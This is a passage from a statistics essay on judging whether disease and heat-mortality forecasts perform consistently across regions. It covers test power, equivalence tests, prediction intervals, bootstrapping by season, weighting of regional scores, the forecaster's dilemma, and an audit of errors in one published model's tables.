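If every province had the same true accuracy, the total would average 11 and exceed 19.7 only 5% of the time. The actual total is 9.6, and chance alone would produce one at least that high 57% of the time. Leaving out Seville, whose scores in the paper's main results table don't match its number of heatwaves, gives 9.5 on 10 degrees of freedom, which is also consistent with equal accuracy.

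The chi-square distribution is an approximation here, and a common rule is to use it only when each province has at least five expected errors. Only Córdoba, Madrid, Badajoz and Seville have that many. A computer can avoid the approximation by shuffling the 206 correct and 49 wrong results among the 255 heatwaves thousands of times and counting how often the total reaches 9.6.

### How large a gap the test can miss

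The data fit equal accuracy everywhere, but they may fit large differences just as well. An analyst can check this by assuming a difference and calculating how often the test would detect it, known as the test's power. A simulation draws a random result for each heatwave from the assumed accuracies, runs the chi-square test, and repeats both steps thousands of times. A formula can also approximate the power.

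Suppose DeepTherm's true accuracy is 85% in Córdoba, Madrid and Badajoz, which have 152 of the 255 heatwaves, and lower in the other nine provinces. The approximate power is:

| True accuracy in the other nine provinces | Gap | Chance that the test detects a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 points | about 30% |
| 70% | 15 points | about 50% |
| 65% | 20 points | about 75% |

If DeepTherm's error rate were 30% in nine provinces and 15% in the other three, the test would miss this 15-point gap about half the time. The finding of "no significant difference between provinces" therefore reflects how little the test could detect and doesn't justify the phrase "consistent performance".

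This weakness is well known in medicine, where researchers use the same kind of test to check whether several trials of a treatment agree. According to training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, the test has low power when studies are few or small, and reviewers treat a p-value below 0.10 as significant, rather than the usual 0.05. With many studies, according to the same slides, the test detects differences too small to matter. A dengue forecast scored in thousands of municipalities could fail the test because of gaps of one or two points.

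### Fixing a tolerance beforehand

To show that a forecast is similarly accurate across strata, we need a test that it can fail for lack of data. In an equivalence test, the tester assumes that the forecast's accuracy in two regions differs by more than some tolerance, then checks whether the data contradict this. The tolerance must depend on how the forecast will be used. A health agency might decide that it can issue the same instructions to hospitals in two provinces if the accuracy of the warnings for each province differs by less than 10 points. It should decide this before anyone sees the scores, because otherwise it can choose a tolerance just wide enough for the forecast to pass.

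The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction of the difference. At the 5% level, the regions pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the tolerance. Córdoba and Madrid, the two provinces with the most heatwaves, make a good example:

1. The difference in accuracy is 84.9% − 80.0% = 4.9 points.
2. Its standard error is √(0.849 × 0.151 / 53 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.075, or 7.5 points.
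3. The 90% interval is 4.9 ± 1.645 × 7.5, or −7.4 to 17.2 points.
4. The upper end is beyond 10 points, so the test can't establish that the two provinces are equivalent.

Showing that the forecasts are about equally accurate in the two provinces would take a lot of data. If both had a true accuracy of 81%, each would need about 260 heatwaves for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test. Madrid province had 50 in the seven test summers, so at that rate it would need about 37 summers.

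A simpler requirement is a minimum score for every province. If the agency asks for at least 70% accuracy, a province passes when the lower end of its Wilson interval is above 70%. Only Badajoz (76%) and Córdoba (73%) pass. For most of the other ten, there is too little evidence to tell whether accuracy reaches 70%. Even 70% is a low minimum, because issuing an alarm every time would have been right for 73% of all the heatwaves. If every province must pass, the tester doesn't need to correct for running twelve tests, because a lucky pass in one province can't make up for a failure in another.

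### The likely score in a new region

Pairwise tests become unwieldy with many regions and can't estimate scores for a region not yet included. A random-effects model handles both problems. It assumes that each region has its own true score, that the true scores vary around an average with a standard deviation called τ (tau), and that each observed score is the true score plus sampling noise. Its most useful output is a prediction interval, the range that should contain the true score of a new, similar region. Snell, Hua and colleagues (2016), in *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data*, consider this interval the best way to express how consistent a prediction model is.

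In an invented example, six regions have skill scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.35, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.08.

1. The average is 0.25.
2. The variance of the six scores is 0.021.
3. Sampling noise accounts for 0.08² = 0.0064 of this. The rest, 0.0146, is the estimate of τ², so τ is about 0.12.
4. The standard error of the average is √(0.021 / 6) = 0.059.
5. The prediction interval is 0.25 ± t × √(τ² + 0.059²). For six regions t is 2.57, and the interval runs from −0.10 to 0.60.

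The confidence interval for the average uses only the standard error in step 4, and runs from 0.10 to 0.40. The model could plausibly be worse than the reference forecast in a new region, but someone who saw only this interval might conclude that it is better everywhere. Cochrane's handbook warns that people often mistake the confidence interval for a measure of how much the results vary. With many regions, the interval can become very narrow even if the results differ widely between them.

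(The value of t comes from a table and depends on the number of regions. Cochrane uses the row for one fewer than that number and Snell and colleagues the row for two fewer, which would widen the interval slightly, to −0.12 to 0.62. When the standard errors differ between regions, software gives the more precise scores more weight.)

The model also gives the probability that a new region will meet a standard set in advance. In the example, the chance that a new region's true skill is above 0.1 is about 84%. Snell and colleagues calculated this kind of probability for a model that predicts deaths from breast cancer, tested in eight countries. They called its performance good if it ranked patients well enough and its predicted risks were neither too extreme nor too similar. The chance of good performance in a new country was 22% with an average baseline risk, and 67% when the researchers re-estimated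 the baseline risk in each country. Fitting baseline mortality to local records may improve a heat forecast in the same way.

A model can be accurate on average but far off in some populations. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg that was tested in 12 studies. On average, it predicted 1.02 cases for each one that occurred, but the prediction interval for this ratio in a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72.

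### When the prediction interval is too narrow

This method can go wrong, as it does for DeepTherm's provinces. The usual estimate of τ is zero whenever the chi-square total is below its degrees of freedom, and here the total is 9.6 with 11 degrees of freedom. The prediction interval then shrinks to the confidence interval for the average, about 76% to 85%, as if any new province were sure to score in that range.

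The estimate of zero for τ, the standard deviation of true accuracy across provinces, means only that sampling noise was large enough to explain the observed differences. The data can't guarantee that true accuracy is the same in every province. If τ were really 8 points, so that most provinces had true accuracies between 65% and 97%, a chi-square total of 9.6 or lower would still occur about one time in nine.

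*Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (Noma and Schwarzer, 2026) simulated this problem with 4 to 20 studies. The standard intervals contained the new study's true value much less than 95% of the time, especially with only five studies. The paper's alternative draws thousands of values of τ that are compatible with the data, instead of using a single estimate. For each value, it draws an average and a new region's score, then takes the middle 95% of the new-region scores. This brought coverage close to 95% or slightly above it, with somewhat wider intervals. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) also found that intervals which ignore the uncertainty in τ typically miss their stated coverage. Cochrane advises using prediction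 intervals only with about five or more studies, and a tester with three or four regions would do better to report the individual scores.

Intervals around scores near 0% or 100% can also include impossible values. For example, 90% ± 15 points reaches 105%. Analysts can avoid this by calculating the interval on the logit scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), and converting its ends back. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* includes a plan to do this for the C-statistic (the same measure as the AUC).

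A prediction interval applies only to regions like those in the data, with forecasts made in the same way. DeepTherm was trained on each province's own deaths, so an interval from these scores would apply to another Spanish province where the model was also trained on local deaths. An interval for places without death records has to come from a spatial holdout, in which the model is scored on regions left out of training.

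### Regions that share a heatwave

All the calculations so far treat the 255 heatwaves as independent. But neighbouring provinces often share a hot spell, and heatwaves in the same summer also share a network and a baseline, because DeepTherm updates both once a year. Hamill and Juras (2006) point out in *Measuring forecast skill* that weather forecast errors at neighbouring locations are correlated, while standard tests for combining tables of hits and misses assume independent cases.

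The standard remedy is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, applied to whole years or events instead of single forecasts:

1. Group the forecasts by year, keeping all regions together.
2. Draw as many years as there are in the test, at random, allowing the same year to come up more than once.
3. Recalculate every score from the drawn years.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results.

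In an invented test over seven summers with 20 heatwaves each, the forecast is right 19, 18, 12, 17, 18, 10 and 18 times, or 112 out of 140 (80%). The Wilson interval, which assumes independence, is 73% to 86%. Resampling the summers gives about 67% to 91%, almost twice as wide, because the result depends heavily on how many summers like the third and sixth are in the sample.

The same procedure works for scores that have no simple formula, such as skill scores and the WIS. It can also give an interval for the gap in accuracy between two regions. If a hard summer lowers accuracy by 20 points in both Madrid and Toledo, the accuracy of each is quite uncertain, but the gap between them hardly changes. Each bootstrap draw includes both regions' results for the same summers, so the interval reflects this dependence. Treating the two regions as independent would make the gap look more uncertain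 than it is.

Testers can adapt the chi-square test in a similar way. They shuffle results only among the provinces that the same hot spell affected, rather than among all 255 heatwaves. A spell that was hard to forecast then stays hard in every shuffle, and the test compares provinces under the same conditions.

Resampling whole events also requires deciding where one event ends. For heat, a tester could merge heatwaves that overlap in time into one event, but whole summers are safer for a model that changes once a year. Dengue forecasts need to be resampled by whole season. If a model predicts the epidemic's peak a month too early, its forecasts will be wrong for nearly every week of that season, and resampling single weeks would count this one mistake many times.

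Resampling whole years with replacement works poorly when there are very few years. The Brazilian challenge has three validation seasons, which can form only ten different samples. The worst season has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of being drawn all three times, and so does the best. Both chances exceed 2.5%, so the 95% interval runs from the worst season's score to the best season's. With three seasons, it is more honest to report all three scores than an interval. Even with seven summers, the intervals tend to be slightly too narrow.

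### Testing many regions

A tester with enough data may want to know which regions differ from the rest. Testing each of Brazil's 27 states at the 5% level would flag 1.35 states on average even if the forecast were equally good in all of them. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%.

With hundreds of places, a funnel plot can show how much variation to expect by chance. Riley and colleagues plotted a heart-disease model's score in each of 364 UK doctors' practices against the precision of that score, with limits that widen as the practices get smaller. About 5% of practices, or 18, should fall outside the limits by chance, so they treat the outliers as places to investigate rather than proven failures.

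Two corrections are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged regions. It sorts the p-values (each the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/m, the second with 5% × 2/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It then flags the region with the last p-value that is within its limit, along with all the regions before it.

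Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented test of ten regions. The other five are all above 0.15.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Flagged without correction | Flagged by Benjamini–Hochberg | Flagged by Bonferroni (limit 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 | yes | no | no |
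| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | yes | no | no |

The choice between Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg depends on what happens to a flagged region. Bonferroni suits a public statement that the forecast fails in a particular state. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of states for the developers to examine, where one false lead among several good ones does little harm. Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid when the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, as tests of neighbouring regions usually do.

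Both corrections reduce the chance of declaring a difference that isn't there, but they also make real differences harder to detect. They are therefore unsuitable for a developer who wants to show that a forecast is consistent. After a strict correction, hardly any region will differ significantly from the rest, and the less data there is, the more consistent the forecast will seem. A claim of consistency should rest on a tolerance or a prediction interval instead.

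The number of tests also includes those that nobody reports. A tester who compares regions, age groups, years and lead times has run dozens of tests, even if they write about only the one striking gap. Riley and colleagues advise naming the possible causes of differences in advance, and Cochrane treats explanations that researchers think of after seeing the results as hypotheses at best. A tester who suspects from Zaragoza's 68% that DeepTherm performs poorly there can confirm it only with new data, such as results from the next few summers, because the low score prompted the suspicion.

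## Summarising many strata in one number

A health ministry choosing between two dengue models will rarely work through 27 rows of scores, so someone has to condense them. The quickest way is to compute a single pooled score from the cases in all strata. This score can look excellent even when the forecast has no skill in any stratum.

### Skill from two unpredictable islands

Hamill and Juras demonstrate this with an imaginary planet with two small islands and unpredictable weather. The daily maximum temperature varies at random around +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible forecast is the local chance of a temperature above zero, which is the same every day. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored these forecasts. The skill should have been 0, but it rose steadily as α increased.

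One of their scores was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the effect on the Brier skill score follows in four steps:

1. Call the chance of a temperature above zero on the warm island p. It equals Φ(α), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below α. At α = 1, p is 0.84. On the cold island the chance is 1 − p, or 0.16.
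2. The warm island's forecast is p every day. Its squared error is (1 − p)² on the days above zero, which are a share p of all days, and p² on the rest. The average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), or 0.133 at α = 1. The cold island's average is the same.
3. In the pooled data, the temperature is above zero on half of all days. The reference forecast is therefore 50% everywhere, with a Brier score of 0.5² = 0.25.
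4. The pooled skill is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which is 1 − 4Φ(α)(1 − Φ(α)).

| α | Chance on the warm island | Chance on the cold island | Pooled skill | True skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.47 | 0 |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.91 | 0 |

The same arithmetic applies to two cities where 84% and 16% of heatwaves are deadly. A forecast that repeats the local share before every heatwave gets a pooled skill of 0.47, although it can't distinguish one heatwave from another in the same city.

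The skill scores given earlier for DeepTherm's age groups have a mild form of this problem, because they compare all twelve cities with a single constant rule. For level 2 alarms in the under-65 run, the rule was to raise the alarm every time. That was wrong in 229 of 649 heatwaves, which gave DeepTherm a skill of 0.14. In Madrid, only 78 of the 166 heatwaves reached level 2, so never raising the alarm would have been wrong 78 times there instead of 88. Switching to that rule for Madrid alone lowers DeepTherm's skill to about 0.10.

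The pooled score of 0.47 is defensible if the reference is a forecaster who knows only the average of both islands. Hamill and Juras accept that the score can be calculated this way but argue against it, because readers will see skill where there is none. Pooling also makes models harder to compare, since a good and a mediocre forecast both score close to 1 when the climates differ enough. The pooled reference is easier to defend for a spatial holdout, because nobody knows the local base rate in a city with no health records, and a model that predicts it correctly has shown some skill.

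### Scoring each climate separately

To fix this, the tester can calculate the skill separately for each group of places with a similar base rate, then average the results, weighted by the number of cases. On the two islands this gives 0, the correct value. Alternatively, the tester can define the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a day when mortality is in the top tenth for that place. Hamill and Juras also recommend first running the reference forecast through the scoring procedure. If its skill isn't 0, the procedure is faulty.

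Skill has to be calculated for each stratum before averaging. In Hamill and Juras's example, a forecast gives a 5% chance of more than 5 mm of rain at each of two locations, and both stay dry. The usual chance is 5% at location A and 25% at location B.

| | Forecast's squared error | Reference's squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location A | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.00 |
| Location B | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 0.96 |
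| Average of the two skills | | | 0.48 |
| Skill from the summed errors | 0.0050 | 0.0650 | 0.92 |

Summing the errors across places before calculating skill weights each place by the error of its reference forecast, so location B counts 25 times as much as location A. A national dengue skill score calculated from summed WIS is weighted the same way, so the states with the largest epidemics mostly determine it.

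The difference between pooling and averaging is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the contiguous United States with the equitable threat score, which is hits as a share of all hits, misses and false alarms, after subtracting the hits expected by chance from both the hits and the total. Pooling all the forecasts in one table gave a score of 0.415. Sorting the places into six groups by how often it rains, scoring each group and averaging the scores gave about 0.28.

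Scoring each stratum separately works less well when strata are small, because a few odd results can dominate an average of noisy skill scores. Estimating the local base rate from the same few cases also gives the reference forecast an unfair advantage. With five heatwaves, the reference's error is on average 20% too low, so a forecast that gives the exact true chance would seem worse than the reference. Estimating the base rate from earlier years or grouping provinces with similar base rates avoids this. In the rain data, using more than six groups made little difference.

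### A high R² with nothing behind it

Pooling regions of different sizes can easily inflate R². In an invented example, a model forecasts the same number of dengue cases every week.

| Region | Observed cases in three weeks | Forecast for each week | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8, 10, 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 80, 100, 120 | 100 | 0 |
| Large | 400, 500, 600 | 500 | 0 |
| All nine weeks together | | | 0.95 |

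The squared errors add up to 20,808. The squared distances from the overall average of 203 cases add up to 429,008, so R² is 1 − 20,808/429,008 = 0.95. Almost all of the variation is between large and small regions and could be predicted from population figures alone.

Hydrologists have the same problem when they score river-flow predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which has the same formula. Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *The divide and measure nonconformity*, show that the overall score can't be lower than the worst subset score but can be higher than the best. In their example, two parts of a river's record score 0.77 and 0.75, and the whole record scores 0.80. For one river in a dry region, four single years scored below 0 while the whole period scored above 0.7.

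They warn against concluding that the model failed in those four years, since this kind of score tends to be low when the flow hardly varies. To compare years, they suggest dividing the squared error by a fixed variance, such as that of the training period. Scores that average the errors of individual forecasts, such as the mean absolute error or the WIS, don't need this correction, because the pooled value lies between the values for the best and worst strata. This also holds for the case-adjusted WIS that Coelho uses, though pooling it weights each state by its cases.

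Averaging the R² of each region removes the inflation, but a region with little variation can then pull down the whole average. If a region has 10, 10 and 11 cases in three weeks and the forecast is 11 each week, it is never wrong by more than one case, yet R² is −2. Averaging this with two regions at 0.9 gives −0.07. *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) recommends adding a constant to the denominator when a series varies little, but notes that this generally changes which forecast gets the best score. *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) calculates R² within each grid cell and hour, and leaves out cells with fewer than five weather stations or no variation. A health table could use a similar minimum, as long as it lists the regions left out.

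### Choosing the weights

Any average of regional scores needs weights, and the choice of weights can determine which model scores best. Suppose a ministry is comparing two heatwave alarms in three regions. One of them, the Coast, is a retirement area, so heat kills many people there.

| | City | Inland | Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Population | 6 million | 1 million | 1 million |
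| Heat deaths | 400 | 100 | 250 |
| Accuracy of model A | 80% | 85% | 60% |
| Accuracy of model B | 75% | 75% | 80% |

| What counts equally | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each heatwave | **79%** | 76% |
| Each region | 75% | **77%** |
| Each person | **78%** | 76% |
| Each death | 74% | **77%** |

Model A scores better when each heatwave or each person counts equally, and model B scores better when each region or each death does. All four averages are valid, but they suit different purposes. Counting heatwaves equally shows how often the warning service will be right over a season. Counting regions equally suits a claim that a forecast generalises, because the regions are then the sample. A national service may prefer to count people equally, and a programme that aims to prevent as many deaths as possible should count deaths equally.

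Some weights also make the average much noisier. DeepTherm's accuracy over the twelve provinces is 80.8% if each heatwave counts equally and 76.7% if each province counts equally. Biscay had only two heatwaves, so one more correct forecast there would raise the second figure by about four points. Weighting by population would give Barcelona province, which had four heatwaves, almost as much weight as Madrid, which had fifty.

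The tester should set the weights from earlier years before seeing any scores. Weighting by deaths in the test years would give the most weight to the regions where the summer turned out worst, and so would favour models that predict too many deaths.

### The worst region, the lower tail and the share of wins

An average can rise while some regions get worse. The simplest safeguard is to report the result for the worst region too. In the invented example, that result is 60% for model A and 75% for model B, which is a good reason to choose B if the ministry must serve every region adequately.

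The worst score is also the one most affected by chance, and it tends to fall as the number of regions grows. If a forecast is truly 80% accurate in each of 27 states, and each state has 20 heatwaves, there is a 59% chance that at least one state scores 60% or lower. The worst of 27 states therefore can't be compared with the worst of five. The average of the lowest fifth of regions is steadier, and so is the lower end of a prediction interval, which also allows for sampling noise.

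The share of regions where the model beats the reference forecast is easy to explain to officials, and one region with very large errors can't distort it. But it doesn't show how much the model wins by in each region, and a model exactly as good as the reference would still win in about half of them. In *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends*, one of the five methods, called DC, had the lowest RMSE only in the state of São Paulo, where the errors were so large that DC could easily have the lowest pooled national RMSE.

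An October 2026 analysis of dengue in Mexico shows how much these summaries can differ in real data. Muslim and colleagues added the Google place data described earlier to TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, and scored forecasts for 2,457 municipalities from January 2020 to August 2025. The table gives the change in WIS for forecasts one month ahead; negative numbers are improvements.

| Summary | Result |
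|---|---|
| Mean change over municipalities | −0.0051 (better) |
| Median change | +0.0013 (slightly worse) |
| Share of municipalities that improved | 47.6% |
| Sum of all improvements | 17.61 |
| Sum of all deteriorations | 5.10 |

The mean improved because the gains were much larger than the losses, even though slightly more municipalities lost than gained. A national agency that sends mosquito-control teams wherever they are needed can reasonably use the mean. A mayor deciding whether the new version will help their town should look at the median and the town's own record.

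### Averages that hide outbreaks

Averages over time can hide how well a forecast performs in the few months when a health service needs it. Fuad, Milki and Al Aziz (2026), in *Tactical vs. strategic*, compared ten models that forecast monthly dengue cases in 11 districts of Bangladesh one to six months ahead. The test period, September 2022 to December 2023, included the country's 2023 epidemic. The table compares Prophet, which combines a trend with a seasonal pattern, and SARIMAX, which extrapolates from recent months and the same season in earlier years.

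| | Prophet | SARIMAX |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, all districts and lead times | 3,975 | 6,501 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,241 | 1,621 |
| Average of forecast minus observed cases | −1,240 | +50 |
| Outbreak months detected one month ahead (recall) | 13% | 82% |
| Precision of those alerts | 92% | 89% |

Prophet had the lowest pooled error of the ten models and SARIMAX the highest, but Prophet missed seven of eight outbreak months. Its average error and average bias were almost the same size, so nearly all of its error came from forecasting too few cases. Five other models detected no outbreak months one month ahead, yet their pooled RMSE was within 4% of Prophet's.

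Fuad and colleagues set a separate outbreak threshold for each model, 124 cases a month for Prophet and 197 for SARIMAX, and warn that this makes the alert scores less comparable. But the different thresholds can't explain a gap this large. The published precision and recall imply that Prophet raised only 13 alerts for 92 outbreak months. SARIMAX's higher threshold could only have reduced the number of alerts, and it gives roughly 85 outbreak months, so Prophet's recall would have been at most 15%.

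Second, the pooled error covers all six lead times, while the alert scores in the table are for one month ahead. At one month, SARIMAX also had the lowest RMSE (3,717). It did poorly overall because of the longer lead times, so part of the apparent conflict between accuracy and outbreak detection comes from comparing different lead times. A ministry could use SARIMAX for next month's alerts and another model for planning the season.

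How districts are weighted matters here too. Dhaka alone had 65% of all cases in the test. Prophet had the lowest RMSE in Dhaka and Chattogram, which together had 74% of the cases, while SARIMAX had the lowest in four smaller districts.

Separate scores for normal and outbreak months can mislead too. In that comparison, a plain linear regression had a lower average error than Prophet in both kinds of month, although Prophet had the lower pooled error. This is probably because the two models had different outbreak thresholds. Months with 80 to 124 cases counted as outbreaks for the regression, whose threshold was 80, but as normal months for Prophet. These months are harder to forecast than typical normal months and easier than typical outbreaks, so moving them from the normal group to the outbreak group lowers the average error of both groups without improving any forecast. A tester should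 therefore use the same threshold for every model.

Prophet's lead was modest. Fuad and colleagues tested it for significance against four other models and found significant differences only in absolute error one month ahead. Four months of 2023 had 65% of all cases in the test data, so the ranking depends largely on one epidemic.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Outbreaks matter most, but judging models only on the months with many cases favours forecasts that exaggerate, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. They drew 10,000 random outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and noise with twice that part's variance, and compared three forecasts.

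| Forecast | Average error, all cases | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The predictable part (the best possible forecast) | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| The long-run average every time | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| The predictable part plus 2.5 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The third forecast is deliberately and badly wrong, yet it ranks first on the extreme cases. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, Lerch and colleagues write, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". An honest forecaster then faces the dilemma of whether to be accurate or look good.

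Scoring forecasts only on months with extreme outcomes can favour the worse forecast, because extreme outcomes are partly bad luck. Suppose the same conditions lead to 50 dengue cases four times out of five and to 200 cases the fifth time. Always forecasting 50 gives an average error of 30, and always forecasting 200 gives an average error of 120. But in the months with 200 cases, the forecast of 50 has an error of 150 and the forecast of 200 has an error of 0. Recall has the same weakness because it counts only the months when an outbreak occurred, so a constant alarm gets 100%.

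Muslim and colleagues grouped their Mexican results by the number of cases later observed in the month being forecast. They put municipality-months with no reported cases in one group and divided the rest into low, medium and high groups. One month ahead, adding the place data improved the WIS by 0.0012 in the months without cases and by 0.0172 to 0.0266 in the other three groups. Three months ahead, it made forecasts worse in months without cases and better in the medium and high groups. They conclude that the place data helps most in active outbreaks.

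A model that simply forecast more cases everywhere would produce the three-month pattern. The paper describes small overpredictions in quiet months, and the three-month forecasts did not improve across all municipality-months taken together. There is therefore no good evidence that the three-month forecasts help in outbreaks. The one-month result is stronger because the overall WIS improved (95% interval for the change −0.0081 to −0.0027), which overprediction alone can't achieve. But the sorted results still can't show how much of the gain was in places that could have been identified as high-risk beforehand.

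To find that out, a tester can sort places by something known when the forecast was made. In the same paper, Muslim and colleagues do this for cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, classifying 403 health zones as endemic, sporadic or dormant using only data from before the test. The gains were largest in the 15 endemic zones. In forecasts made eight weeks ahead, the share of the five highest-ranked zones that had an outbreak rose from 33% to 40%. The Mexican case records go back to 2015, so a tester could sort the municipalities by their cases from 2015 to 2019 and score them again from 2020.

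The tester can also group observations by forecast value, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends. For example, the tester collects all the months for which a model forecast about 200 cases and checks whether the average outcome was about 200. A model that forecasts too many cases fails this check because many of those months had few cases.

A score for probability forecasts can emphasise extremes without excluding any observations. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score uses only levels above a fixed threshold, such as 200 cases a month, and compares the forecast probability that cases will exceed each level with whether they did. Quiet months still count, so a model that gave a high chance of an outbreak is penalised when none comes. Lower scores are better, and in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the best possible forecast scored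 0.018 and the exaggerated one 0.575.

However, the long-run average scored 0.019, almost the same as the best forecast, so a score that concentrates on rare events may require a lot of data to separate two reasonable models. In most of the tests by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecast was closer to the truth. They know of no obvious fix for forecasts that give only a single number. They also found that the dilemma disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, so it should distort rankings less for dengue forecasts one month ahead than for forecasts of a whole season.

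## Checking a published claim of consistent performance

A reader can test a claim of consistency without rerunning the model if the paper includes enough numbers. Xu and colleagues published both DeepTherm's scores for each city and province and the counts behind them. Few papers allow this much checking, and a reader could not find most of the problems below without those counts.

The audit needs only a spreadsheet. It should start from the newest version of the paper, because authors often correct tables between a preprint and the journal article. The figures here come from the 2025 paper and its supplement, and figures from any corrected table should replace them.

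### Compare the scores with a constant alarm

The paper compares DeepTherm with two earlier models of heat deaths and two standard machine-learning methods. It does not compare DeepTherm with a rule that treats every heatwave as deadly, which is roughly what a service that issues warnings based on temperature alone already does.

In the cities, 471 of 649 heatwaves reached level 1, so a rule that raises an alarm for every heatwave is right 72.6% of the time. Its recall is 100%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.726 × 1 / 1.726 = 84.1%. DeepTherm's accuracy is higher, at 74.9%, but its F1 is slightly lower, at 83.8%.

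| Test | DeepTherm's accuracy | Best constant rule's accuracy | Skill | DeepTherm's F1 | F1 of always alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, level 1 | 74.9% | 72.6% (always alarm) | 0.08 | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| Cities, level 2 | 69.6% | 52.5% (never alarm) | 0.36 | 69.7% | 64.4% |
| Provinces, level 1 | 80.8% | 72.5% (always alarm) | 0.30 | 87.0% | 84.1% |
| Provinces, level 2 | 65.1% | 56.9% (never alarm) | 0.19 | 62.4% | 60.3% |

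At level 1, DeepTherm has the same accuracy as the constant alarm in seven of the twelve cities (Alicante, Barcelona, Bilbao, Málaga, Orense, Seville and Zaragoza). It is less accurate in Badajoz and Toledo, and more accurate in Córdoba, Madrid and Valencia.

The two can differ only when DeepTherm raises no alarm, which happened for 113 of the city heatwaves, 64 harmless and 49 deadly. If each had been equally likely to be harmless or deadly, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 19% of the time, even if the heatwaves were independent. In the provinces the split was 42 to 21, which would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the evidence there is much stronger.

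By the same counts, a health service that switched from a constant alarm to DeepTherm in the cities would avoid 64 false alarms but miss 49 deadly heatwaves. The switch is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least 49/64, or 77%, as bad as a missed deadly heatwave. Few health services would consider false alarms that bad, although some of the 49 heatwaves were probably labelled deadly by chance.

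DeepTherm adds more at level 2. In the cities, its F1 is 69.7%, against 64.4% for constant alarms, and it makes 196 mistakes, against 308 for the better constant rule. As in the under-65 run, part of this advantage comes from applying the same constant rule to all twelve cities. If each city uses whichever constant rule suits it better, the rules make 221 mistakes and DeepTherm's skill falls from 0.36 to about 0.11. In Madrid, never raising the alarm does slightly better than DeepTherm. The 0.11 slightly understates DeepTherm's skill, since nobody knows beforehand which rule will suit each city, but 0.36 overstates it.

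### Recompute the printed cells

A spreadsheet can recalculate every printed score from the four counts. This check found errors in the main provincial results table and the supplement.

| Place | Problem | What the counts give |
|---|---|---|
| Alicante and Biscay provinces, level 1 | The printed precisions look swapped | 100% for Alicante (1 of 1 alarms), 50% for Biscay (1 of 2) |
| Orense province, level 1 | Wrong F1 | 90.9% |
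| Seville province, level 1 | A score of 79.0% is impossible with 36 heatwaves | Accuracy of 77.8% (28 of 36) |
| All provinces, level 1 | The total column does not follow from the rows | Accuracy of 80.8%, F1 of 87.0% |
| Madrid city, level 2 | The four counts add up to 162 heatwaves | The city had 166 |
| Seville province, under 65 | The counts add up to 39 heatwaves at both levels | The province had 36 |
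| Toledo province | 8 alarms at level 2 but only 7 at level 1 | Every level 2 alarm should also be a level 1 alarm |

Seville's score of 79.0% cannot be the share of its 36 heatwaves that were forecast correctly, because 28 correct forecasts would give 77.8% and 29 would give 80.6%. At least 62 cases are needed for a share to round to 79.0%.

The total column could weight each heatwave or each province equally. The choice changes precision (85.4% or 82.6%), recall (88.6% or 88.2%) and F1 (87.0% or 84.3%), in addition to the gap in accuracy mentioned earlier. A table's total column should be labelled with the weighting used.

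Toledo's counts are inconsistent with the method, in which the two alarms should differ only in their thresholds. This could be because the two levels come from separate runs of the network. Checking the prediction logs could settle this.

These errors are small, and none of them changes the comparison with the constant alarm by much. Of the supplement's 116 sets of four counts, 113 add up to the right number of heatwaves. For deaths at all ages, the number of deadly heatwaves in every city and province also matches the paper's separate table of heatwave statistics. The errors look like copying mistakes rather than signs of a faulty experiment, but anyone quoting DeepTherm's scores should still calculate them from the counts.

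Many papers print scores without counts. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, describe a way to check those too. The reader needs only the number of events and non-events:

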